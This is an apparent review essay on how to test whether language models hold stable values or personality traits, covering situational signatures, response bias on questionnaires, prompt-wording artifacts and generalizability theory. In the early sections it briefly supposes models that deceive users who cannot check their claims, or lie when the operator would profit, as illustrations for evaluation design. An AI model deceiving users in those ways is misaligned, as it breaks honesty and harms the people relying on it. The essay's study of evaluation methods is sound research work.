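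Language models fit the theory easily because a released model's parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, while each prompt activates the network differently. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites the theory as a reason to separate stable structure from situational activation when using models to simulate people. But a model with no coherent values also has fixed parameters, so stable structure can't be evidence of a trained value unless the tester can say what the structure contains and what it will lead the model to do.

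### Whether a stable pattern is the right standard

Adults and adolescents also rank their values differently in different parts of their lives. In a 2012 study, Ella Daniel and colleagues asked adolescents in Israel and Germany to rate how important values were to them in the family, at school and in their country. Older adolescents distinguished more sharply between these contexts than younger ones did, and immigrants more sharply than the majority population. The researchers connected this to the more complicated social worlds of these two groups. Ewa Skimina, Jan Cieciuch and Shalom Schwartz have studied values over much shorter periods, by asking people during the day what they are doing and which values it expresses. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, which allows for some of this variation because a goal can guide someone's whole life and still matter more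 at work than at home.

The philosopher John Doris went further in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that the psychological evidence supports only narrow, local traits and gives little support to broad ones such as courage and honesty. A sailor may be reliably brave in rough weather with friends aboard but not in other dangers. If the same is true of models, a developer has no general honesty to measure. It would have to test honesty separately in medical advice, sales and coding, and could not assume that a good result in one carries over to another. The camp study is compatible with this view, but Mischel and Shoda would add that local traits have a common source, so someone who understands that source can predict behavior in a new setting.

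Developers promise more than either of these positions requires. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to an actor, who can change voice and manner for a part while keeping the same underlying values. OpenAI's Model Spec separates rules that neither businesses nor users can override from defaults that they can, which include many of its guidelines on style. Both companies expect a model's manner to vary while certain commitments stay fixed.

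A stable signature alone is too weak a standard for those commitments. A model that predictably deceives only the users who can't check its claims is no more honest than the person who lies only to her parents and teachers. Mischel describes two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Mischel rightly argues that these patterns are clues to each person's motives and goals, and the first man's pattern is also a reason to dislike him. A signature can show what a respondent's values are, but those values may still be wrong.

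Uniform behavior is also a poor standard, partly because testers often count the wrong thing. A tester who counts attempts to deceive the reader, rather than false sentences, won't mistake fiction for dishonesty. The developer can reasonably require the rate of deception to stay near zero in every situation and let everything else about the prose vary. This approach works less well for values that compete with each other. How much a model should protect a user's privacy depends on who is asking and what is at risk, so no single rate is right. For such values, the tester has to compare how the model's behavior varies with how it should vary under the value, and count a change as a failure only if the value doesn't justify it.

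### Predicting the pattern in advance

Any set of results can be described as a signature after the tester has seen it. If a model is tested in ten situations, someone defending the claim that it has a signature can invent a reason for each rise and fall across the ten rates. Mischel and Shoda also warn that behavior will not vary meaningfully across features that interest the researcher but are trivial to the person. This is reasonable, but it makes such claims harder to refute, because when no stable pattern appears, a defender can always reply that the tester chose the wrong features.

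We can test a signature by writing it down and then checking whether it predicts behavior in situations that weren't used to find it. The camp study did this in a limited way, since the second half of its data came from new encounters of the same five kinds. A stricter test would use a new kind of situation. For example, if a child is aggressive toward adults who warn and punish but not toward peers who tease, we might predict aggression toward an adult who refuses a request.

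Suppose a tester finds that a model answers honestly in 95% of runs when its operator has nothing to gain from a lie, and in 60% when the operator would profit. The tester writes new scenarios about insurance, travel and home repairs, in half of which the operator would profit from a lie, and uses this signature to predict rates of 95% and 60% again. A prediction based on the model's overall average would be 77.5% for every scenario. If the new rates are 90% and 65%, the signature is off by 5 percentage points in each group and the average by 12.5. The signature is then worth using because it predicts a difference between situations that the average can't.

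A pattern can pass this test even if it has nothing to do with the value. If a model lies whenever the request is in capital letters, a tester can predict its lies perfectly in every kind of scenario. But capital letters have no bearing on whether a lie is justified, so the pattern is a training defect. The profit example is a more worrying defect, because the feature that triggers the lies is the one an honest model most needs to resist.

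### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to models, though they have shown variation far more often than stable patterns. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps). The questionnaire scores the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to anxiety and low mood). The prompts told each system that it was in one of six places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marrying or losing a job.

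Some scores changed a lot. After a "divorce", the extraversion of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell by 10.3 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. AutoGen, a framework running on GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several of the places named in the prompts, while the model on its own typically lost about 2. The software around a model can therefore affect its scores more than the place named in the prompt does.

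The comparison between models is harder to trust. Yu and colleagues write that divorce disrupted Claude Sonnet 4 even more than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude has the smallest change of the four models in their table of average changes. A large change is also hard to interpret, because a model that gives more anxious answers after a "divorce" may just be portraying a divorced person well.

Yu and colleagues ran the neutral questionnaire five times and found little difference between runs, which establishes that the scores are repeatable. For the places and events, they only compared scores with and without the context, which shows that scores vary but not whether the pattern of variation is stable. To find signatures, a researcher would need to write a second set of descriptions of bars, campuses and divorces in different words and check whether each model's profile recurred.

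In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) studied a model's conversations instead of its questionnaire answers. They drew on Whole Trait Theory, which combines Fleeson's view of traits as distributions of behavior with an account of the goals, beliefs and emotions that produce the behavior. They instructed the model to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits, then had it talk to a neutral partner in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress.

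The same instruction had different effects in different settings. Extraverted agents reached agreement about the artworks in 80% of conversations and introverted ones in 40%, but in the refund dispute the figures were 10% and 20%. Han and colleagues conclude that the variation was coherent adjustment to each setting rather than random fluctuation. This conclusion goes further than their results allow. Every agreement rate they report is a multiple of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten conversations, in which case a single conversation could account for the reversal in the refund dispute. They also used only one version of each setting, so they could not check whether the pattern would recur in a second dispute or a second rescue. They leave whether models have the mechanism that the theory describes to future work.

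*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model's apparent traits changed with its assigned role and style of expression, even when its personality instructions stayed the same. The researchers add that this doesn't imply that models have personalities in the psychological sense. Like Han and colleagues, they studied personalities requested in a prompt, which may behave differently from values that developers train into a model.

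In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside two small models for the kind of system that Mischel and Shoda describe. They had each model answer questions on 30 topics in contrasting personalities, such as extraverted and introverted, and recorded which neurons (individual computing units) responded to the contrast. Different neurons responded on different topics, and the largest differences between topics within one trait were comparable to the differences between traits. Questions on the same topic produced similar activity, which Wei and colleagues regard as evidence of a consistent situation-behavior pattern.

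This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers displayed the clusters with a statistical method that uses the topic labels to find the directions that best separate the topics, so we should expect fairly clean clusters. Questions on the same topic also share vocabulary, which could make the activity similar regardless of personality.

Wei and colleagues did use new situations, but to test how well they could induce a requested trait. They adjusted the neurons that matched the topics most similar to each new question, and another model rated how strongly the trait came through. The average rating was 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for the best rival methods that required no further training. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) also altered internal features linked to traits and checked the effect on a separate set of situations. Both studies show that people can impose a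 personality on a model in new situations, but not that a model has a signature of its own when nobody intervenes.

The most ambitious attempt to put a formula to the variation concerns values directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and scored the answers on Schwartz's ten basic values. They put each question to 106 models against 625 backgrounds. The backgrounds combined four kinds of pressure, namely economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, each at five levels of intensity. For each value and each kind of pressure, they then fitted a curve:

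size of the shift = (a × p) − (b × p²)

Here p is the intensity of the pressure from 0 to 1, a is the strength of the response to mild pressure, and b is how much the response levels off as pressure grows. If a is .4 and b is .2, the value shifts by .15 at half intensity and by .20 at full intensity, so the second half adds only a third as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues report that power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while universalism and benevolence (concern for everyone and for those close to us) barely shifted.

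A curve of this kind is useful as a signature because it makes definite predictions for untested intensities and scenarios. Zhang and colleagues say that their predictions generalize in this way. Their main evidence for the curve is that it accounts for more of the variation than a straight line does, for all ten values. But a straight line is the same formula with b set to zero, and an extra term can never worsen a least-squares fit to the data that produced it. The improvement would be much stronger evidence if it also appeared in data left out of the fit. A researcher could fit the curve at four levels of pressure and predict the fifth, or fit it on one set of stories and predict another. The formula also uses only the size of a shift, not its direction, so a model that becomes more obedient under pressure and one that becomes more defiant can have the same curve.

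Zhang and colleagues ran one check on a separate dataset, but it tested predictions about how to change a model's values, not the shape of the curve. For two small models and ten values, they predicted the least intensive intervention that would work: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, or one of two kinds of further training. They were right in 14 of 20 cases. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so predicting a prompt every time would have been more accurate.

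## A personality inventory given to 56 language models

Questionnaire scores, like those Yu and colleagues compared before and after a "divorce", describe a model's traits only if its answers depend on the content of the questions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested this on 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and found that the models' scores differed mostly because of answering habits unrelated to that content.

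Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and had from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers gave the models 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five of these make up the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits that 20,993 people had already answered. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and 1,507 people had completed them. The researchers did not assign personas to the models. In the main analysis, each model saw one item at a time in a new conversation and gave its most probable answer, so each model counted as one respondent.

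### Items that count in opposite directions

A response bias is a tendency to favor one end of a scale or one option label regardless of the item's content. Questionnaire designers can detect it by including items that are scored in opposite directions. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreeing with it raises the score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone with a bias toward agreeing agrees with both.

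The same idea works for choices. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a tester can't tell a preference for risk from a preference for the letter B. If it is option B in only half the problems, a respondent who likes risk will switch letters, while one who likes B will keep choosing B. Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which trait and bias favor opposite answers. An instrument is fully orthogonal when half of its items are reverse-keyed.

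### Separating the trait from the bias

The researchers describe each answer with a simple model:

answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The sign is plus for forward-keyed items and minus for reverse-keyed ones. On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3, so if noise averages out over many items, a respondent's mean answers are:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 6 − trait + bias

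Solving these two equations gives the trait and the bias:

trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − 3

Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items for agreeableness and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0. The model is close to neutral on agreeableness but rates almost any statement a point too high.

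To find out whether trait or bias explains more of the difference between respondents, we can look at how the two means vary together. A respondent with a higher trait has a higher forward mean and a lower reverse mean, but one with a higher bias has a higher mean on both. The covariance of the two means is therefore:

covariance = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

The correlation has the same sign as the covariance, so it is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are unrelated to each other, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation, and a little rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

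bias share = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

A correlation of −1 means bias explains none of the difference between respondents, 0 means it explains half, and +1 means it explains all of it.

### What the models and the people did

| Correlation between forward and reverse means | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
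| 51 models (see below) | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

People who agreed more with "I worry about things" tended to agree less with "I keep my cool", whereas models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% between people.

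Five models gave the same number in answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations remain clearly positive (second row of the table). Meyer and colleagues also considered whether models misread negative wording, since many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". Dropping the reverse-keyed items with a negation changed no correlation by more than .08.

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters ranged from −.14 to −.25 across traits and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

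Meyer and colleagues add that even the proprietary models look more biased than people when compared with the average human, because averaging removes the noise in each person's answers. Averaging thousands of people also cancels out the biases of those who agree too readily and those who disagree too readily, while each model's bias remains. The median person is a fairer comparison, and by that standard the best models are already close to people on some traits.

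The source of the bias is unclear. If post-training had taught models to please people by agreeing, we would expect most of them to rate statements too high, but Meyer and colleagues found that some rated them too high and others too low. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, had already found that nine earlier models did not share the usual human survey biases, and that all nine changed their answers in response to misspellings that don't affect people. The bias in Meyer and colleagues' models was fairly stable across questionnaires of the same type, but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks. A model's answering habit can therefore be more consistent than the trait a tester is looking for.

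### How the choice of items can make a profile

The invented model above scores 4.2 for agreeableness on a test that has only forward-keyed items. On a test with only reverse-keyed items, the tester subtracts the model's mean answer from 6 and gets 2.2. The same model would seem warm on the first test and rather hostile on the second. With eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, it would score 3.8, so a tester can produce almost any score between 2.2 and 4.2 by choosing the proportion of each kind of item.

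Meyer and colleagues compared real models in this way on the 14 instruments that had enough items of both kinds. Their index of average bias is higher when the gap between the two profiles is larger. The average person scored .09, the proprietary models averaged .23 and the open-weight models .48. The gaps were larger for risk than for personality. The researchers suggest that the training data probably contains more about personality tests. If so, some of the models' better performance on those tests may come from familiarity with them.

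Testers can make this mistake even when a questionnaire has a high reliability score. The best-known such score, Cronbach's alpha, can be calculated from the number of items and the average correlation between them, using the Spearman-Brown formula. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average. Ten items with that average correlation give an alpha of .94, which most psychologists would call excellent.

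Now suppose that the correlation of .61 comes entirely from bias, and that the tester rewrites five of the ten items to be reverse-keyed. After the tester flips the scores on those five, a respondent who agrees with everything scores high on half the test and low on the other half. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 have the same keying and still correlate at +.61, while 25 have opposite keying and correlate at −.61. The average correlation falls to −.07, and alpha becomes negative.

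The real results were similar. Across the 29 instruments, an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between its items for the models, compared with −.41 for people. On fully balanced instruments, the models' consistency fell to about zero. The pattern held when the researchers reversed the order of the options, let the models see their earlier answers, or read the answer probabilities directly.

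Choice tasks did no better than questionnaires, which matters because many tests of trained values ask a model to pick between an honest option and a dishonest one. One of the risk tasks is flawed, though, because the position of the risky option depends on whether the lottery is about winning or losing money. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model that had learned this pattern would look biased toward one position even though it was responding to the content.

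### Why another team found reliable scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave the same 300-item questionnaire to 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* and reached a much more favorable conclusion. They limited this conclusion to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", and kept that wording when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

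Each model answered as 1,250 simulated respondents, created by combining 50 short biographies ("I like to garden", "I live on a farm") with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale. Scores from Google's PaLM 62B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, were unreliable, with alphas between −.55 and .67. OpenAI's GPT-4o had alphas between .95 and .97, and its scores correlated at .90 on average with its scores on a second, shorter Big Five questionnaire.

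The questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait, so a bias toward agreeing with every statement could not by itself produce an alpha of .97. When GPT-4o answers as a shy character, it must disagree with most of the outgoing statements and agree with the quiet ones.

The two teams disagree mainly because they compared different respondents, so both findings can be true of the same model. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with one another, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters played by a single model. Suppose a model rates every statement one point too high, whichever character it plays. All 1,250 simulated respondents then share the same bias, so the variance of the bias is zero, and the correlation between forward and reverse means is −1 if we ignore noise. The test would therefore detect no bias, even though every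 forward-keyed score was one point too high. The biographies also add variance in the trait, which raises reliability.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) objected to this method in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They compared it to asking one person to take a test repeatedly while pretending to be different people, and then declaring the test reliable. They tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models without biographies, using three equivalent prompts from earlier studies. The scores for most traits differed significantly between prompts, and also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

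Serapio-García and colleagues did test more than questionnaire answers. They told four models to be, for example, "extremely" anxious or only "a bit" talkative, had them write social media posts, and scored the posts with separate software. The questionnaire and post scores correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in research on people. But the same instruction had shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the result mainly shows that a model can follow a personality instruction in two tasks.

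### When every model has the same value

A stronger objection to Meyer and colleagues' conclusion is that the bias share depends on how much respondents differ in the trait, and developers may be training their models toward the same values. If every model were firmly honest, the variance of honesty would be close to zero, and almost all the remaining variation would come from bias.

Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.25 points in each of two groups of respondents. In a varied group of people, agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bias share is .0625/(.25 + .0625), or 20%. In a group of models that all have an agreeableness of about 4.5, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the bias share is .0625/(.01 + .0625), or 86%. The models are no more biased than the people, and all are clearly agreeable, but their bias share falls within the range that Meyer and colleagues report.

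The results for proprietary models suggest that this happens to some extent. Their typical bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was no larger than the median person's. But their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open-weight models. Because their bias was of ordinary size, the most likely explanation is that these models differ from one another in the traits much less than people do. With only ten proprietary models, this inference is tentative.

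Models that developers had successfully trained to be agreeable should score near the top of the agreeableness scale. Meyer and colleagues found that the 56 models clustered near the midpoint on every trait. The questionnaire therefore did not detect a strong shared disposition in most of the models, so the objection fails as a general explanation of the results.

A trait score at the midpoint doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the trait. A model that answers 5 to every item averages 5 on both the forward and the reverse-scored items, so its trait score is exactly 3, however it would behave in a conversation. In that case the questionnaire has failed to measure the trait. Meyer and colleagues point out that items such as "I like to go to parties" may make little sense for a system without a body, and they leave open whether models have dispositions that a better instrument could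 find.

There is also some evidence that instruction training shifts different models' scores in the same direction. Serapio-García and colleagues found that instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than versions without that training on the four traits that people consider desirable, and lower on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues argue that a tendency to give socially desirable answers would appear as variance in the trait, but this is true only if models differ in that tendency, because a tendency they all share equally raises the average without adding variance.

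Finally, extraversion and a taste for lotteries are not values that developers try to instil. To test honesty, a developer would need a balanced set of items about honesty, and could then judge each model on its own. For example, a forward mean of 4.6 and a reverse mean of 1.4 give a trait score of 4.6 and a bias of zero. If 50 models all had these means, their honesty scores would not vary, but the questionnaire would still show that each model describes itself as honest.

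### Centering in Schwartz's questionnaires

Researchers who study values in models often use Schwartz's questionnaires, which handle response bias differently. In the most common versions, respondents read short portraits of people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. The score for each value is the mean of the raw ratings, according to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents one version. Because no portraits are reverse-keyed, a high score on a single value could reflect either the value itself or a habit of choosing high numbers.

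Schwartz's solution is centering, or subtracting a respondent's average rating across all the portraits from each of their scores. If a model rates everything one point too high, its average is also one point too high, and the error cancels out. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) quotes Schwartz's argument that the tradeoff between values is what influences behavior, so researchers should measure each value's importance relative to the others. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that ranking gives relative importance directly, while rating gives absolute importance, from which researchers can work out priorities.

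Centering suits questions about profile consistency, because a tester can check whether a model puts benevolence above power in two situations without knowing how high its ratings are overall. Correlating the model's ten scores in one situation with its ten scores in the other ignores any constant bias, even without centering.

But centering removes real differences along with the bias. Suppose one model rates benevolence at 6 and the other nine values at 5, while another rates benevolence at 3 and the others at 2. Both get a centered benevolence score of +0.9, although the second model's rating of 3 means that the benevolent person is not much like it. Borg and Bardi argue that people with high average ratings may be guided more by values in general, and present evidence that the average can be meaningful. It could be meaningful for models too, but Meyer and colleagues found large biases,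 so it is risky to assume this without a separate check.

Centering also works only if the bias shifts every rating by the same amount, which can't happen when the bias would push some ratings past the top of the scale. Suppose a model's true ratings of three values are 5, 4 and 2, and its bias is +2. The scale stops at 6, so the model answers 6, 6 and 4. Centering can't restore the difference between the first two values, so the model appears to rank them equally.

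Meyer and colleagues suggest a simple alternative that nobody has yet tested, reversing the scale for half of the items. On half of Schwartz's portraits, 6 would mean "very much like me", and on the other half it would mean "not like me at all". This would expose a preference for high numbers without requiring new portraits, but not a preference for the words "like me", because a model with that preference would change its number to match the words. To catch that, a tester would need pairs of portraits that describe opposite people, such as one who takes care never to annoy anyone and one who enjoys provoking others, and would check whether the model rates itself as similar to both.

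## Personas crossed with prompt wordings

Reversing the scale for half of a questionnaire's items changes only one part of the prompt. A prompt also contains instructions, labels for the answer options and often a description of a character for the model to play, and researchers usually write only one version of each. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied these parts together to find out how much of a measured personality comes from the character and how much from the phrasing.

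### Five characters and 625 prompts

The study tested 13 open-weight models (0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters) on two personality questionnaires: the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and a tendency to manipulate people. Each model answered as five different characters. One of them, Antonia Crockett, is a 28-year-old who likes photography and yoga, puts off reviewing her finances and drinks coffee while coding late at night.

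The researchers used five versions of each character's description, five task instructions adapted from earlier studies, five wordings of each item (such as "Is talkative" and "Has a lot to say") and five sets of option labels (such as 1 to 5 and A to E). They tested every combination, which gave 625 prompts per character for each item. Only the character is supposed to affect the answer. If the character Antonia seems more talkative when the options have letters instead of numbers, Schwager and colleagues call the difference a prompt artifact.

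For each prompt, they recorded the probability the model gave each of the five options. They compared prompts using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another. Suppose a model gives "agree" 70% and "strongly agree" 30%. If new labels raise "agree" to 100%, then 30% of the probability has moved one step, and the distance is 0.3. If that 30% moves to "strongly disagree" instead, it has moved four steps, and the distance is 1.2.

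Prompt changes that should have made no difference shifted the models' answers on the Big Five Inventory, which uses a five-point scale. For the same character and item, the average distance between the answers to two prompts ranged from .50 points in one of the Ministral models to 1.05 points in the smallest Qwen model.

### Dividing up the variation

A small distance can be a bad sign, because a model that fails to process part of a prompt won't react when that part changes. Schwager and colleagues therefore compared the effect of the phrasing with the effect of the character. The invented answers below illustrate this comparison.

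| | Options labeled 1 to 5 | Options labeled A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Shy character | 2 | 3 |
| Outgoing character | 4 | 5 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between every pair of answers, divided by the number of answers, which is (1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 5. The same calculation for each character separately gives 1/2 for the shy one and 1/2 for the outgoing one. Holding the character constant therefore leaves 1 of the 5 units, so the character explains 80% of the total variation. By the same method, the labels explain 20%.

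The artifact share is the part of the explained variation that comes from phrasing, here 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. If the labels moved each answer by two points and the character moved it by one, the share would be 80%. In the real study, the researchers added up the percentages for all four kinds of phrasing before calculating the share.

In most models, changing the task instruction or the option labels shifted answers more than rewording the item or the character's description did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and the Llama models to labels. The artifact share was above 50% for most models and most items on the Big Five Inventory. On the Short Dark Triad, it was 80% to 100% for the typical item in most models. The character explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters some items had an artifact share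 above 50%.

These shares are less damning than they seem. If the character and each of the four kinds of phrasing explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80%, even though no kind of phrasing mattered more than the character. The share also depends on how much the characters differ. A hermit and a party host would probably have produced a lower share on questions about extraversion. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may say too little about personality.

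Some of the supposedly equivalent versions also differ in meaning. One instruction told the model to match its description in its responses, while others did not mention the description. One rewording of Antonia's description turned her habit of putting off financial reviews into "financial struggles", which would justify more anxious answers. Rewording the descriptions had little effect, so this flaw matters less than the one in the instructions. Option labels provide the clearest test, because they carry no meaning that could justify a different answer.

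### Generalizability theory

In a 1972 book, Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory, a more general way to divide up variation in scores. The tester first names the object of measurement, the thing the scores are meant to describe. For Schwager and colleagues, this is the character. The other sources of variation, such as instructions and labels, are called facets.

Suppose a developer tests many models for honesty, using several scenarios in several wordings. The object of measurement is now the model, or respondent, and the facets are scenario and wording. Each score is a sum of eight parts:

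score = overall average + respondent + scenario + wording + respondent-by-scenario + respondent-by-wording + scenario-by-wording + residual

The respondent part is how much more or less honest a model is than the others on average. The scenario part is how much a scenario raises or lowers lying across all models. An interaction is an effect that appears only in a combination. For example, a model that is unusually dishonest in sales scenarios, but not elsewhere, has a respondent-by-scenario effect. The residual contains both chance and any three-way pattern, such as a model that lies in just one wording of one scenario. The tester can't separate the two with only one answer per combination of model, scenario and wording.

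In a generalizability study, the tester estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Each model's average score contains some error, so the variance of those averages overstates the true differences between models. The tester estimates this error from how much the differences between models change across scenarios and wordings, then subtracts it. In a small study, the resulting estimate can be negative, and researchers then usually set it to zero.

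In a decision study, the tester uses these estimates to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. For ranking respondents, the relative coefficient is the respondent variance divided by itself plus three kinds of error:

- the respondent-by-scenario variance, divided by the number of scenarios
- the respondent-by-wording variance, divided by the number of wordings
- the residual variance, divided by the number of scenarios times the number of wordings

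In an invented example, the variance is .20 for respondents, .30 for respondent by scenario, .10 for respondent by wording and .40 for the residual. With one scenario in one wording, respondents' share of the variance in average scores is .20/(.20 + .30 + .10 + .40), or .20. With one scenario in 100 wordings, it is .20/(.20 + .30 + .001 + .004), or .40. With twenty scenarios in five wordings each, it is .20/(.20 + .015 + .02 + .004), or .84.

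| Scenarios | Wordings | Answers per respondent | Relative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .20 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | .40 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | .65 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | .82 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | .84 |

The last four designs all need 100 answers from each model. Rewording a single scenario is the worst use of those answers, because the respondent-by-scenario variance stays at .30 however many wordings the tester writes. The Spearman-Brown formula can't be used for this comparison because it assumes all tests are interchangeable.

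The respondent-by-scenario term bears on the claim that a value is a trait. The .20 represents differences in honesty that hold across scenarios, while the respondent-by-scenario term, .30, represents differences that appear only in particular scenarios but persist when the wording changes. If the tester could remove all error from wording and chance, honesty in one scenario would correlate with honesty in another at .20/(.20 + .30), or .40. These models would differ in a general trait of honesty, but most of the lasting differences between them in any one scenario would be specific to that scenario. Under the theory, those specific differences count as error when the tester wants to generalize across scenarios, but they also make up Mischel's situation-behavior signatures.

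If all the models were equally honest on average, the respondent variance would be zero, and adding scenarios would not raise the coefficient above zero.

### Fixed facets and absolute scores

These calculations treat scenarios as a random facet, meaning that the tested scenarios are a sample from a larger set the tester cares about. A hospital that will use a model for one task can instead treat that scenario as fixed, which makes the respondent-by-scenario variance part of what the hospital wants to measure. With 100 wordings, the coefficient is (.20 + .30)/(.20 + .30 + .001 + .004), or .99, compared with .40 for honesty in general.

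The relative coefficient measures rank order, so it is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers every model's score equally. But an unusually easy set of scenarios could lift every model above a required standard of, say, 95% honest answers. The absolute coefficient therefore also includes the variance of scenarios, wordings and their interaction as error. Suppose these variances are .25, .05 and .05. With 20 scenarios in five wordings, the absolute coefficient is .20/(.239 + .0125 + .01 + .0005), or .76, compared with .84 for the relative one.

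The same distinction changes how we should read the artifact share. In the example where letters moved each answer by two points, the artifact share was 80%, but the outgoing character scored one point above the shy one under both sets of labels. A tester who used the same labels throughout would rank the characters perfectly. The artifact share includes shifts common to all the characters, and Schwager and colleagues left interactions out of their analysis. Their results therefore give strong reason to distrust absolute scores, but they don't show whether characters keep their order when the prompt changes.

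### Characters after a conversation

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, had tested this with an earlier generation of models. They told 21 models, including Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, to play 60 characters from Tolkien's novels or 50 real people. Each model, in character, had a short conversation with another copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then answered Schwartz's 40-item value questionnaire.

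The researchers first measured the rank-order stability of the characters' values across topics. The most stable model, a version of Mixtral, had an average correlation of .43 when playing Tolkien characters and .50 when playing real people. In studies that followed human participants over time, the correlation was .57 between ages 10 and 12 and .66 between ages 20 and 28. The characters' order therefore changed more between conversation topics, such as chess, than the participants' order changed over those years.

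Because each topic came with a newly generated conversation, the correlations also reflect chance differences between conversations. In generalizability theory terms, the character-by-topic variance is confounded with the residual. Two conversations about chess might have changed the characters' order nearly as much as one about chess and one about poetry. The characters' values would be unstable either way, but the change of topic might not be the cause.

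Profile stability looked much higher. Without a persona, Mixtral ranked its ten values in much the same order after every topic, with an average correlation of .84. But some values tend to rank above others in nearly every culture, so different people also have similar profiles. The high correlation may therefore partly reflect a typical human ranking that the model learned from its training data.

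As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from .42 to about .16, but each character's profile remained as stable as before. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters were drifting toward similar values. A tester who checked only profiles would have concluded that the model was staying in character and missed that the characters were becoming more alike.

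### Persona prompts in later models

Later studies used different designs, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Developers have since replaced all six models. The study examined whether a model's answers within one conversation fit together as a person's do. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighboring values tend to go together and opposite values conflict. For example, people who value independence usually also value novelty and care less about conformity.

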